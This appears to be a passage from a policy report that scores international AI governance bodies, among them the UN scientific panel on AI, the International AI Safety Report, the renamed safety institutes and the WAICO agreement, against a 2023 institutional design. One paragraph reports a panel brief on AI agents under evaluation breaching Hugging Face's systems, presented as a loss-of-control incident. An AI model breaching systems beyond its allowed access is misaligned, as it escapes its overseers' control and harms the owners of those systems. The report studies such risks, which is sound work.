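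### Matching without the name

The following procedure, which is the author's own, keeps names out of the decision until the end:

1. Remove the body's name, its acronym and any analogies, such as "an IPCC for AI", and put a neutral label like "Body A" in their place.
2. From the founding document, list what the body's members or staff have to do and what they have to produce. Leave out general aims such as strengthening trust, which nearly all AI bodies share.
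3. Match each item on the list to one of the eight functions, or to none.
4. Only then record the name, along with any earlier names and the dates of the changes.

A treaty organization's founding document is its treaty, and a UN body's is usually a resolution. Informal groups may have only a mission statement or a web page, which is weaker evidence because the organizers can rewrite it at any time. If an institution's tasks change later, the scorer repeats the second and third steps with the new text and keeps both results, with their dates.

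Coders will often guess which body they are looking at, since almost anyone who follows AI policy would recognize a 40-member scientific panel that reports to the UN. Writing down the tasks first still helps, because it makes "issues calls to action" hard to confuse with "assesses the scientific evidence". A team can go further by having one person prepare the text and another do the matching.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

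The ITU commission launched in July 2026 is a good test, because its name and its famous members make it look like a major new scientific or regulatory body. According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us*, commissioners meet once a year at ITU's summit, examine how people, data and AI agents work together, and issue "calls to action" that pair shared priorities with concrete initiatives. This is how it compares with the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues described:

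| | Commission on Frontier AI (proposed in 2023) | AI for Good Global Commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly scientific experts in the working groups, with broad geographic representation in the main decision-making bodies | 27 company heads, executives and investors, 8 national leaders and ministers, 6 officials of international organizations, 3 others |
| Model | IPCC and similar scientific bodies on biodiversity and the ozone layer | Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development |
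| Main product | Assessments of the evidence | Calls to action |
| Priority | A scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Trust, access and practical uses, especially in developing countries |

The membership figures are the author's count from the list of 44 founding members that ITEdgeNews published. The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ho and colleagues wanted a buffer between experts and policymakers, but the members include both heads of state and executives whose products any serious assessment would have to cover. The eight national officials come from Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, so neither frontier state has a government representative.

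The list does not identify anyone by a university post. In the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 45 organizations and individuals objected to the apparent absence of meaningful academic and civil society representation. They also asked ITU to clarify how the commission relates to the UN scientific panel. ITU's overview does not explain which body does what.

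ITU and UNESCO, with other partners, founded the Broadband Commission in 2010 to promote internet access. Its record suggests what the new commission might become. It has published 15 annual editions of its *State of Broadband* report and set up 36 working groups, so it has done some assessment as well as advocacy. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, illustrates the limits of this voluntary approach by noting that a quarter of the world's people are still offline after 15 years.

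The new commission's stated priority is also closer to development work than to science. Its founders called bridging digital divides a key focus. Before the first meeting, Marc Benioff told Axios (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*) that members would concentrate on AI infrastructure, on uses in health, education, food security and disaster response, and on trust and safety. At the meeting, commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and real-world AI solutions, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

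Under the name-blind procedure, the commission could match two functions, building consensus and enabling access, but it fits access better. Despite its name, it resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative more than the Commission on Frontier AI. So far, its members have called for access but have not supplied any AI systems. Because discussion alone earns no points, the author scores it 0 for both functions.

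An annual assessment of advanced AI, modeled on *State of Broadband*, would justify changing that score to 0.5 for consensus building. Even then, not all of it would be new, because Ho and colleagues already counted ITU's AI for Good initiative among the efforts that existed in 2023.

### Dropping "safety"

In 2025 the British and American institutes removed the word "safety" from their names, and the evaluation network to which both belong later did the same. A new name doesn't necessarily mean new tasks, so a scorer has to compare each body's tasks before and after the change.

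Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported a significant change in the British approach to AI safety.

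Under the 2023 taxonomy, the AI Security Institute has the same function as it had before its name changed. The 2023 definition of safety research covers misuse and accidents, which mostly excludes bias and free speech, so dropping them does not affect the match. Dropping the risk of people losing control of AI systems would have mattered much more. But Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said the government must not ignore them. The institute still gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it still develops and tests ways to reduce them.

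The American case is more mixed. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Carvao (2025) saw "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and towards speed and competitiveness, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the move as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

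The U.S. Department of Commerce told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. This work is still safety research under the 2023 definition. But CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. Ho and colleagues wanted an international organization to harmonize rules, which may be harder when a national body has orders to resist other countries' rules. The scorer should therefore keep the match to safety research and record the international task separately as a change of substance.

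The evaluation network changed its name last. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work. Thirteen months later, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced a "re-focus" and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten members did not change: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

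| Area of work | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share results | Build a shared scientific understanding of how to measure capabilities, with no mention of risks |
| Testing | Work towards common best practices, perhaps with joint tests | The main task |
| Guidance | Develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests | Develop "internationally recognised approaches" to evaluation |
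| Inclusion | Share information and tools with countries in every region and at every level of development | No specific commitment |

Testing and guidance clearly remain, but the emphasis on risk has faded and inclusion is much less prominent. Although the word "safety" appears more than a dozen times in the mission statement, it appears in the announcement only as part of the old name. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, by the digital policy project CADE, describes a change of "mandate and name". That is a stronger claim than what the British government announced, and a task may continue even if a press release omits it.

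Some later evidence suggests that the change went beyond wording. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists as an open question for the network whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Members had a practical reason to ask, since some evaluations only measure performance on public benchmarks, but it is still surprising that a former network of safety institutes left the question open. Yet the 2023 definition of safety research includes evaluating dangerous characteristics of AI systems, so the network's work on evaluation methods still falls under that function, though its task is narrower.

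The date of a renaming matters too. The British government announced this one on 9 December 2025, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) traced the change to a statement by the UK institute the day before. A scorer could easily date it to February 2026, when the network published its first list of agreed evaluation practices under the new name. With a cut-off at the end of 2025, that mistake would record the network under the wrong name and with the wrong description of its work.

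Official accounts can also apply a new name to earlier events. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before anything called CAISI existed. Searching the 2024 documents for that name would therefore miss the founder.

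Not every member dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still referred to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. A search for "AI safety institute" would now find those two members but miss the British, American and French institutes, although all five belong to the same network.

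### From the International Panel on AI to the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), one of the bodies in the 2023 baseline, is an example of a proposal that went ahead under a new name but lost its central feature. In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which was to be a global reference point for research and good practice on AI. President Emmanuel Macron of France had compared the idea to the IPCC. The United States was reluctant at first. By June 2020, when 15 founding members including the United States launched the body, it had become GPAI, with a secretariat at the OECD and centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris.

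The international membership and the expert groups remained after that first step, but the comparison with the IPCC mostly no longer applied, because GPAI's experts worked on separate projects and themes instead of regularly assessing the whole field.

In July 2024 GPAI and the OECD combined their AI work in a single partnership. This time GPAI kept its name and its members from outside the OECD, but it was no longer a separate organization. China had never joined GPAI, so neither step brought both frontier states into the same body.

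In terms of function, Canada, France and their partners started one consensus-building effort, which was already under way in 2023 and continues at the OECD. The UN panel is a separate body. Someone who followed only the names would conclude that the 2018 panel failed, that GPAI succeeded it and later became part of something else, and perhaps that the UN finally created the panel in 2025. Since GPAI and the OECD were both in the 2023 baseline, their merger reduces the number of bodies by one and does not by itself add to the gain since 2023.

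### One label for different institutions

A popular analogy can cause more confusion than a name, because people with opposite aims can use it. "CERN for AI" is the clearest case. Ho and colleagues used CERN as a model for the AI Safety Project. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes a similar version, an international laboratory with its own computing facilities and privileged access to companies' models. Some of its supporters think the laboratory should do safety research instead of building its own AI systems.

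Other people use the phrase for a public laboratory that would build frontier models, either to compete with American and Chinese companies or to give governments an alternative to them. Some European versions are mainly meant to secure computing power for the region. In the 2023 taxonomy, building models belongs under "develop frontier AI", an optional function of the Frontier AI Collaborative. A regional computing centre might match the access function, or no function if it served only well-resourced researchers in its region.

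The CERN analogy could fit a safety laboratory or a model developer equally well because CERN's best-known features concern how states cooperate. They pool money for equipment that none could afford alone, and each has one vote on the council. If governments founded a "CERN for AI", the scorer would need to know whether its charter required staff to train frontier models, to study other developers' models, or both. Crediting a model-building laboratory to the AI Safety Project because of the analogy would be a serious mistake, since the laboratory might add to the risks that the project was supposed to reduce.

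Even an identical name can refer to two different designs. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Eight days later, in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposed a treaty organization with the same name and acronym. Huang started from China's original proposal of July 2025 and argued for a body that could harmonize safety standards, monitor compliance and help transfer technology to developing countries. It would borrow inspection methods from the IAEA and add a fund and a shared pool of computing power.

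Huang proposes this design for states to consider, and the signed agreement does not create the compliance powers in it. But the article uses the organization's real name and appeared just after the signing, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a description of what WAICO can do and credit WAICO with monitoring that its 29 signatories never agreed to.

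## Scientific assessment: scoring the Commission on Frontier AI

The Commission on Frontier AI was proposed for a single function, building international consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Two efforts can credibly be said to perform it: the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, a series of assessments that governments requested at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. They overlap in subjects, sources and members, but governments play a different role in each.

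### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created the panel, by consensus in August 2025. The panel synthesizes and analyses existing research and, like the IPCC, does no research of its own. Besides its annual report, it can issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain. The panel interprets this as excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies where they concern the military, though its first report discusses the risk from non-state actors.

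According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, under rules that barred UN employees and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries (the author's count), with two people each from the United States, China and Germany.

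Appointing the panel's members would normally have been a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative objected to the panel's establishment "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

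The resolution gives the panel no budget of its own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, on condition that they are public. When a journalist at a UN press event told Secretary-General António Guterres that there were no such resources, he replied that there would be many ways to find funding. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with editors from the United Nations University and rapporteurs from several UN agencies.

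The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It described an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act on a risk by the time policymakers have good evidence about it. Several of the report's 386 references appear twice, perhaps because the members had to work fast.

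The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and concerned an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. The brief does not predict a severe loss of human control, but the panel refused to treat uncertainty about that outcome as reassurance.

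### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. The interim edition came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and over 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. Governments took part through this panel, to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The nominees gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided what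 to do with it.

The 29 nations include China but not the United States. However, several of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft.

*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, places the report's secretariat in Britain's AI Security Institute. The second edition lists nine staff there and five at Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Its front matter gives no budget and no commitment to pay for further editions, so it is unclear how long the series can continue.

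### Comparison with the 2023 design

The table compares both bodies on five qualities that Ho and colleagues wanted or suggested for the commission.

| Quality | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental standing | The General Assembly created it and appointed its members, but governments have no seats | Governments requested it and nominate advisers, but one government commissions it |
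| Scientific rigour | Experts write the reports; the preliminary report describes no outside review | Experts write the reports; specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society review them |
| Buffer from politics | Members serve in a personal capacity, and neither governments nor the UN approve the text | Writers have the final say over the text |
| Broad representation | Members from 37 countries in all five UN regions | Advisers from 29 countries; most writers work in North America or Europe |
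| Relevance without prescription | Required by the resolution | Makes no specific policy recommendations |

Neither body is intergovernmental in the way the IPCC is. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a slight administrative role in the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. An Oxford paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), went much further, proposing that an Advisory Council be able to amend the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote. Ho and colleagues mentioned line-by-line approval by states only as an option if legitimacy was the main concern, so its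 absence doesn't lower the panel's score here.

The International AI Safety Report has a better-documented review process than the UN panel. Oweke points out that the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released the September brief as an unedited advance version. But an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. The panel had to accept less scrutiny to publish about an incident from the same summer.

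The last row of the table is a match because the UN panel will not tell governments what to do, which fits the 2023 design. Ho and colleagues suggested borrowing the IPCC's aim of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive" to keep the commission's work from becoming politicized. This row is the easiest to misread, since someone who expected a strong institution might mark the panel down for this restraint.

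The panel has mostly kept to this, though at least one passage is borderline. In its preliminary report, the panel argues that AI developers, governments and scientists need more sustained discussions, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them. The wording is cautious and the report lists many other venues, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice a UN panel speaking well of a UN forum. Discussing options is not in itself a failure, because Ho and colleagues also wanted the commission to assess how dangerous dual-use capabilities "ought to be managed", which would be hard to do without mentioning any policies.

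### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either industry or governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published by Tech Policy Press, had several complaints:

- The report names the donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests.
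- The secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policy mandate.
- The report presents a broad consensus and hides the disagreements that 40 experts must have had.
- It warns that developers test their own systems, then relies heavily on evidence from developers and organizations close to them.
- It does not explain why it gives so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risks.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They also do not oppose the project, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

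The panel has a fairly good defence against the charge of state influence. The UN's FAQ, which predates the article, says that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the press release for the September brief repeats this. The members are UN "experts on mission", a status for which each promised not to take instructions from any government. The editors answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration. According to Oweke's account of the negotiations, governments deliberately gave themselves no part in approving the text.

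The secretariat is a weaker point. Oweke reports that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it and hoped to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The staff come from several agencies, but that office coordinates them.

The panel's procedures are weaker still. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the resolution leaves the panel's members to write their own. In February Britain's representative urged them to agree how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed. Tucker and colleagues asked for much the same thing in July.

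The critics have a stronger case on industry. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. The UN panel could therefore keep disclosures confidential and still meet the IPCC's standard, provided that someone independent checked them.

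The complaint about hidden disagreement is partly right. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both "consensus and disagreements", but its report does not show which findings divided the members. The report does list seven areas where the evidence is too thin or uneven for confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on productivity and jobs. The International AI Safety Report has a clearer rule, which allows its writers to note dissenting views in the text.

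Some of these criticisms affect the panel's credibility but not its score. Ho and colleagues wanted a buffer against government interests but did not ask for one against company interests. They also wanted experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development", many of whom work for AI developers. Tucker and colleagues question the emphasis on frontier AI, but that emphasis would also be the purpose of a *Commission on Frontier AI*.

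### Scores for the two bodies

The table below gives the author's scores. The International AI Safety Report has two columns because it could count either as the commission or as the less formal alternative that Ho and colleagues mentioned.

| Criterion | UN panel | Safety Report as the commission | Safety Report as the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function performed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| International membership | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
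| Mandate | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Resources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Actual operation | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **0.7** | **0.6** | **0.7** |
| **Minimum** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The UN panel gets full marks for function because it assesses both opportunities and risks, and its preliminary report is mainly about general-purpose systems. The panel's exclusion of military AI does not lower the mark, since the 2023 definition of the function does not mention it.

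Membership is harder to judge. A frontier state that votes against a UN body does not count as taking part in it, and the United States is counted here as having done so because its representative's stated objection was to the panel's establishment. The vote itself was on a list of 40 names, and the United States had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. The panel's two American members do not count as US participation because they serve in a personal capacity.

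The mark for operation depends on whether the July *Preliminary Report* was the panel's main product. The panel's own descriptions differ. The report's web page gives May 2027 as the date of the "next annual report", which implies that the July report was the first annual report. In its launch announcement, however, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the 2027 report its "first comprehensive report". Operation scores 0.5 because the word "preliminary" in the title suggests that the July report was probably not the main product.

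The International AI Safety Report gets 1 for operation because it has delivered two full editions, the second only ten months ago. It loses half a mark for function because it concentrates on the risks of AI, though it acknowledges the benefits. Its membership mark reflects the absence of an American nominee. The involvement of American universities does not make up for this, because the series reserves places for governments' nominees. It gets more than 0 for resources because it has staff, but less than 1 because it has no published long-term funding.

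### The commission or its alternative

Ho and colleagues suggested "less institutionalized and politically authoritative scientific advisory panels" as a more nimble alternative to the commission. ("Less" presumably applies to both adjectives.) The International AI Safety Report could be an example of either design.

It resembles the commission in that governments asked for it, dozens of them nominate advisers, and it synthesizes research without recommending policies. But the alternative seems to describe it better, because it has no charter from an international organization, and one government commissions it and provides much of its staff. It also appeared quickly, with an interim edition six months after the Bletchley summit, before the UN panel existed even on paper.

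The choice affects only the mandate score. The commission would have a duty to assess opportunities as well as risks, and the series has no such duty. Ho and colleagues did not attach that duty to the less formal panels. The function score stays at 0.5 in both columns because the function is the same in each, building consensus on opportunities and risks. The mean therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

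One could reasonably object to giving the alternative any credit, because Ho and colleagues offered it for circumstances in which the commission would not work, and using a fallback hardly counts as adopting the original proposal. This is a good reason not to treat the International AI Safety Report as the Commission on Frontier AI. It is a weaker reason to deny the series credit for performing the commission's function, which a less formal body can also do. The commission's score is the same either way, because the series does not score higher than the UN panel in either column.

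The UN panel's first months also weaken the assumption that a more formal body must be slow. It produced a preliminary report within four months of its first meeting and a brief on a major incident less than three months later, though setting up the panel took far longer than either.

### Whether two bodies should raise the score

The scoring rule combines two bodies only if they do different parts of the task and have a working connection.

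The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have partly divided the task. The report's second edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues said that this would help it complement the panel. But the panel also covers frontier risks, since its September brief was about loss of control, which has its own section in the report.

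The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are connected mostly through the people they share. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and panel members Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report. The panel's preliminary report also cites the International AI Safety Report series, including for the term "evidence dilemma". But citing the series does not make the panel dependent on it, and neither body describes an agreement on who will assess what. They therefore fail the test, and the function gets the score of the higher-scoring body.

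Combining them would give 0.8, with the entire increase coming from operation. That score would describe a UN panel that has completed two full reports, and no such panel exists. Combining them would also treat the two as independent sources of confirmation, although their agreement means less because their leaders and evidence overlap.

The UN takes the opposite view of the overlap in its FAQ, which says that the panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses" and contrasts it with one-off reports. This gives too little credit to the International AI Safety Report, which had published a full edition before the General Assembly created the panel. The stronger argument for having both is that governments would still have one if the General Assembly decided not to continue the panel or the British government stopped supporting the series. The scoring rule does not measure this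 benefit.

### The score for consensus building

The Global Partnership on AI was probably the best-scoring body in July 2023. The author gives it 1 for operation, because it was already publishing expert reports, and 0.5 for each of the other criteria, for a mean of 0.6. Its main gaps were China's absence and its experts' limited attention to advanced systems.

| Function | Best body now | Mean | Range | Minimum | Mean in July 2023 | Gain |
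|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | UN panel | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The gain is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. The UN panel has a better mandate and does more of the task than GPAI did, but the gain is small because the panel loses half a mark for having delivered only a preliminary report. The gain is also sensitive to GPAI's score for resources. If GPAI's funding in 2023 was secure enough for full marks, the baseline would be 0.7 and the gain would be 0.

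The range comes from three disputed marks for the UN panel. A strict scorer could lower the mark for mandate to 0.5 because the founding resolution sets no rules to protect the buffer between experts and governments, which would reduce the mean to 0.6. A generous scorer could raise membership to 1 by judging that the United States opposed only the list of members, and operation to 1 by counting the July report as the first annual report. Together, these changes would raise the mean to 0.9. The minimum is 0.5 in either case because the panel still depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

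## Rules and monitoring: scoring the Advanced AI Governance Organization

A governance organization has to change what governments and companies do, whereas a scientific commission only has to write reports. Ho and colleagues gave the Advanced AI Governance Organization two required functions, setting standards and supporting their implementation, and two optional ones, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. Each function gets its own five marks, so that a weakened mandate for monitoring is visible even when the standards are strong. The mandate mark covers only the powers and duties that the function needs.

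National regulators do not count here, because the case against national substitutes is strongest for standards and monitoring.

### The WAICO agreement

The newest candidate is WAICO, which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. According to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it will be an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes AI cooperation and global AI governance. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the founding agreement in detail. The table follows that analysis and adds this report's interpretation of how each provision bears on the 2023 model.

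| Article | Provision | Bearing on the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2: purposes | Human-centric AI that is available to all; wider cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment; a narrower "AI divide"; a collective response to AI's risks | Risk is one of four purposes |
| 3: scope | Civilian AI only | Similar to the UN panel's limit |
| 3: functions | Match supply and demand among members; cooperate on capacity building; align development strategies, governance rules and technical standards; cooperate on science and open-source AI; promote global governance and convergence with the UN process; work with other international organizations | One function directly concerns standards, and none concerns monitoring or control of inputs |
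| 5 and 6: organs | A Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat; the Council can create subsidiary bodies | The Council could add a technical committee on safety |
| 7: voting | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds majority | No formal veto |
| 9: finance | Members' annual contributions, outside donations and revenue from projects | A regular budget, once the agreement is in force |
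| 10: membership | Open to all states, with the Council's approval | The United States could apply |
| 15: entry into force | Three ratifications | A very low threshold |
| 17: withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year | Members can leave fairly easily |

The function that matters most for governance covers rules and standards, and its main verbs are "align" and "coordinate". Members could do that by comparing their national laws once a year. They could also do much more, such as agreeing on a common safety test for open-weight models, but the list of functions doesn't require it. The list also doesn't single out advanced AI, the subject of the 2023 proposal.

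Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles or guidelines without a further treaty. This is possible, but a duty to coordinate is a weak basis for making them binding. In Abbott and colleagues' terms for international arrangements, a ratified WAICO agreement would create real obligations, mostly to pay contributions and take part, but its provisions on AI rules would remain imprecise.

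The financial provisions are firmer. The Council will set each member's contribution on a scale derived from the Universal Postal Union's, which has ten classes of countries and an additional one for the least developed. It can also accept money from companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. An AI developer could therefore help pay for an organization that coordinates AI rules, and the Council would decide whether the money met that condition.

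SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that the Council may grant observer status to states that do not join. This could eventually matter for the United States, but an observer would not count as a participating state under the membership criterion.

### How many votes a decision needs

A meeting of the Council is valid only if two-thirds of all members attend. If members cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting.

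Two-thirds of the 29 original signatories is 19.33, so the quorum would be 20. If all 20 voted, a decision would need 14 votes, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.33. Magliveras gives 13, which is 65% of 20. The error may come from taking two-thirds of 19.33, which is 12.9, and rounding up only at the end. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, provided WAICO follows the usual practice of counting abstainers as present but not voting. The Council has not yet written its rules of procedure.

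If WAICO starts with three members, its quorum would be two, and Magliveras also warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That could happen only if the other member abstained. If both voted, both would have to vote in favour, because two-thirds of two is 1.33.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
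| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These figures assume that every member present votes. On that assumption, Magliveras's warning is weaker but still partly holds. In a three-member WAICO, China and one partner could set the rules of procedure and the scale of contributions before most signatories had joined. But China could not do so alone if both other members voted, and together they could outvote it.

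### Ratification by December 2026

The number of signatories has grown since the ceremony on 16 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, bringing the total to 37. By November the Chinese government counted 38. Of the first 37, SESEC lists 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The United States has not signed.

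Ratification has been much slower. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first state to ratify and described WAICO as still being set up (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, "Foreign Ministry: more countries are welcome to join WAICO"). No second state appears to have ratified by 6 December.

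At the cut-off date, the agreement therefore needed at least two more ratifications to enter into force, and WAICO had no Council and no members' contributions to spend. A scorer who relied on headlines would probably get this wrong, because Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced WAICO's creation the day after the signing.

On standard setting, the author gives WAICO 0.5 each for function, membership and mandate, and 0 each for resources and operation, for a mean of 0.3. WAICO gets the same scores on implementation support, based on separate evidence that the agreement provides for capacity building and sharing best practices. Its plans to widen access to AI fall under a different 2023 model. On monitoring and input control, WAICO gets 0 for function and therefore no credit.

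If two more states ratified and WAICO opened next year with a small staff and a one-year budget, its mean score for standards would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, although its powers would stay the same.

### Weak by design, in decline or too new

A low score can have different explanations, and two studies of older institutions help distinguish them. Radoslav Dimitrov's *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) argues that governments sometimes design institutions not to deliver. Its examples include the UN Forum on Forests and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments deprived of any mandate to make or implement policy. According to Dimitrov, empty institutions hide failed negotiations by giving an impression of progress, and they serve as decoys that governments can point to when someone demands a real policy.

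*Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified international economic organizations by what they were actually doing, since many that still exist in law have stopped doing much. About 52% were alive, meaning they functioned and made progress towards their goals. About 38% were "zombies", which still operated but achieved little, and about 10% were essentially dead. Gray found that organizations were more likely to stay alive if they could attract capable staff and those staff had some autonomy.

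A body is weak by design if its founding document doesn't give it the powers it needs. A record of governments refusing to grant those powers would strengthen that diagnosis. A body has decayed if it has the powers but its output has fallen. It is too new to judge if it hasn't had a fair chance to use the powers it was given.

WAICO is too new to judge on resources and operation, but its lack of monitoring powers is part of its design and will remain unless members amend the agreement or sign another one. Gray's figures are a reason not to assume that WAICO will operate as intended once the agreement enters into force, although it is not an economic organization in quite the same sense. Shanghai should be an attractive base for a secretariat, but how much autonomy the secretariat's officials will have is unknown.

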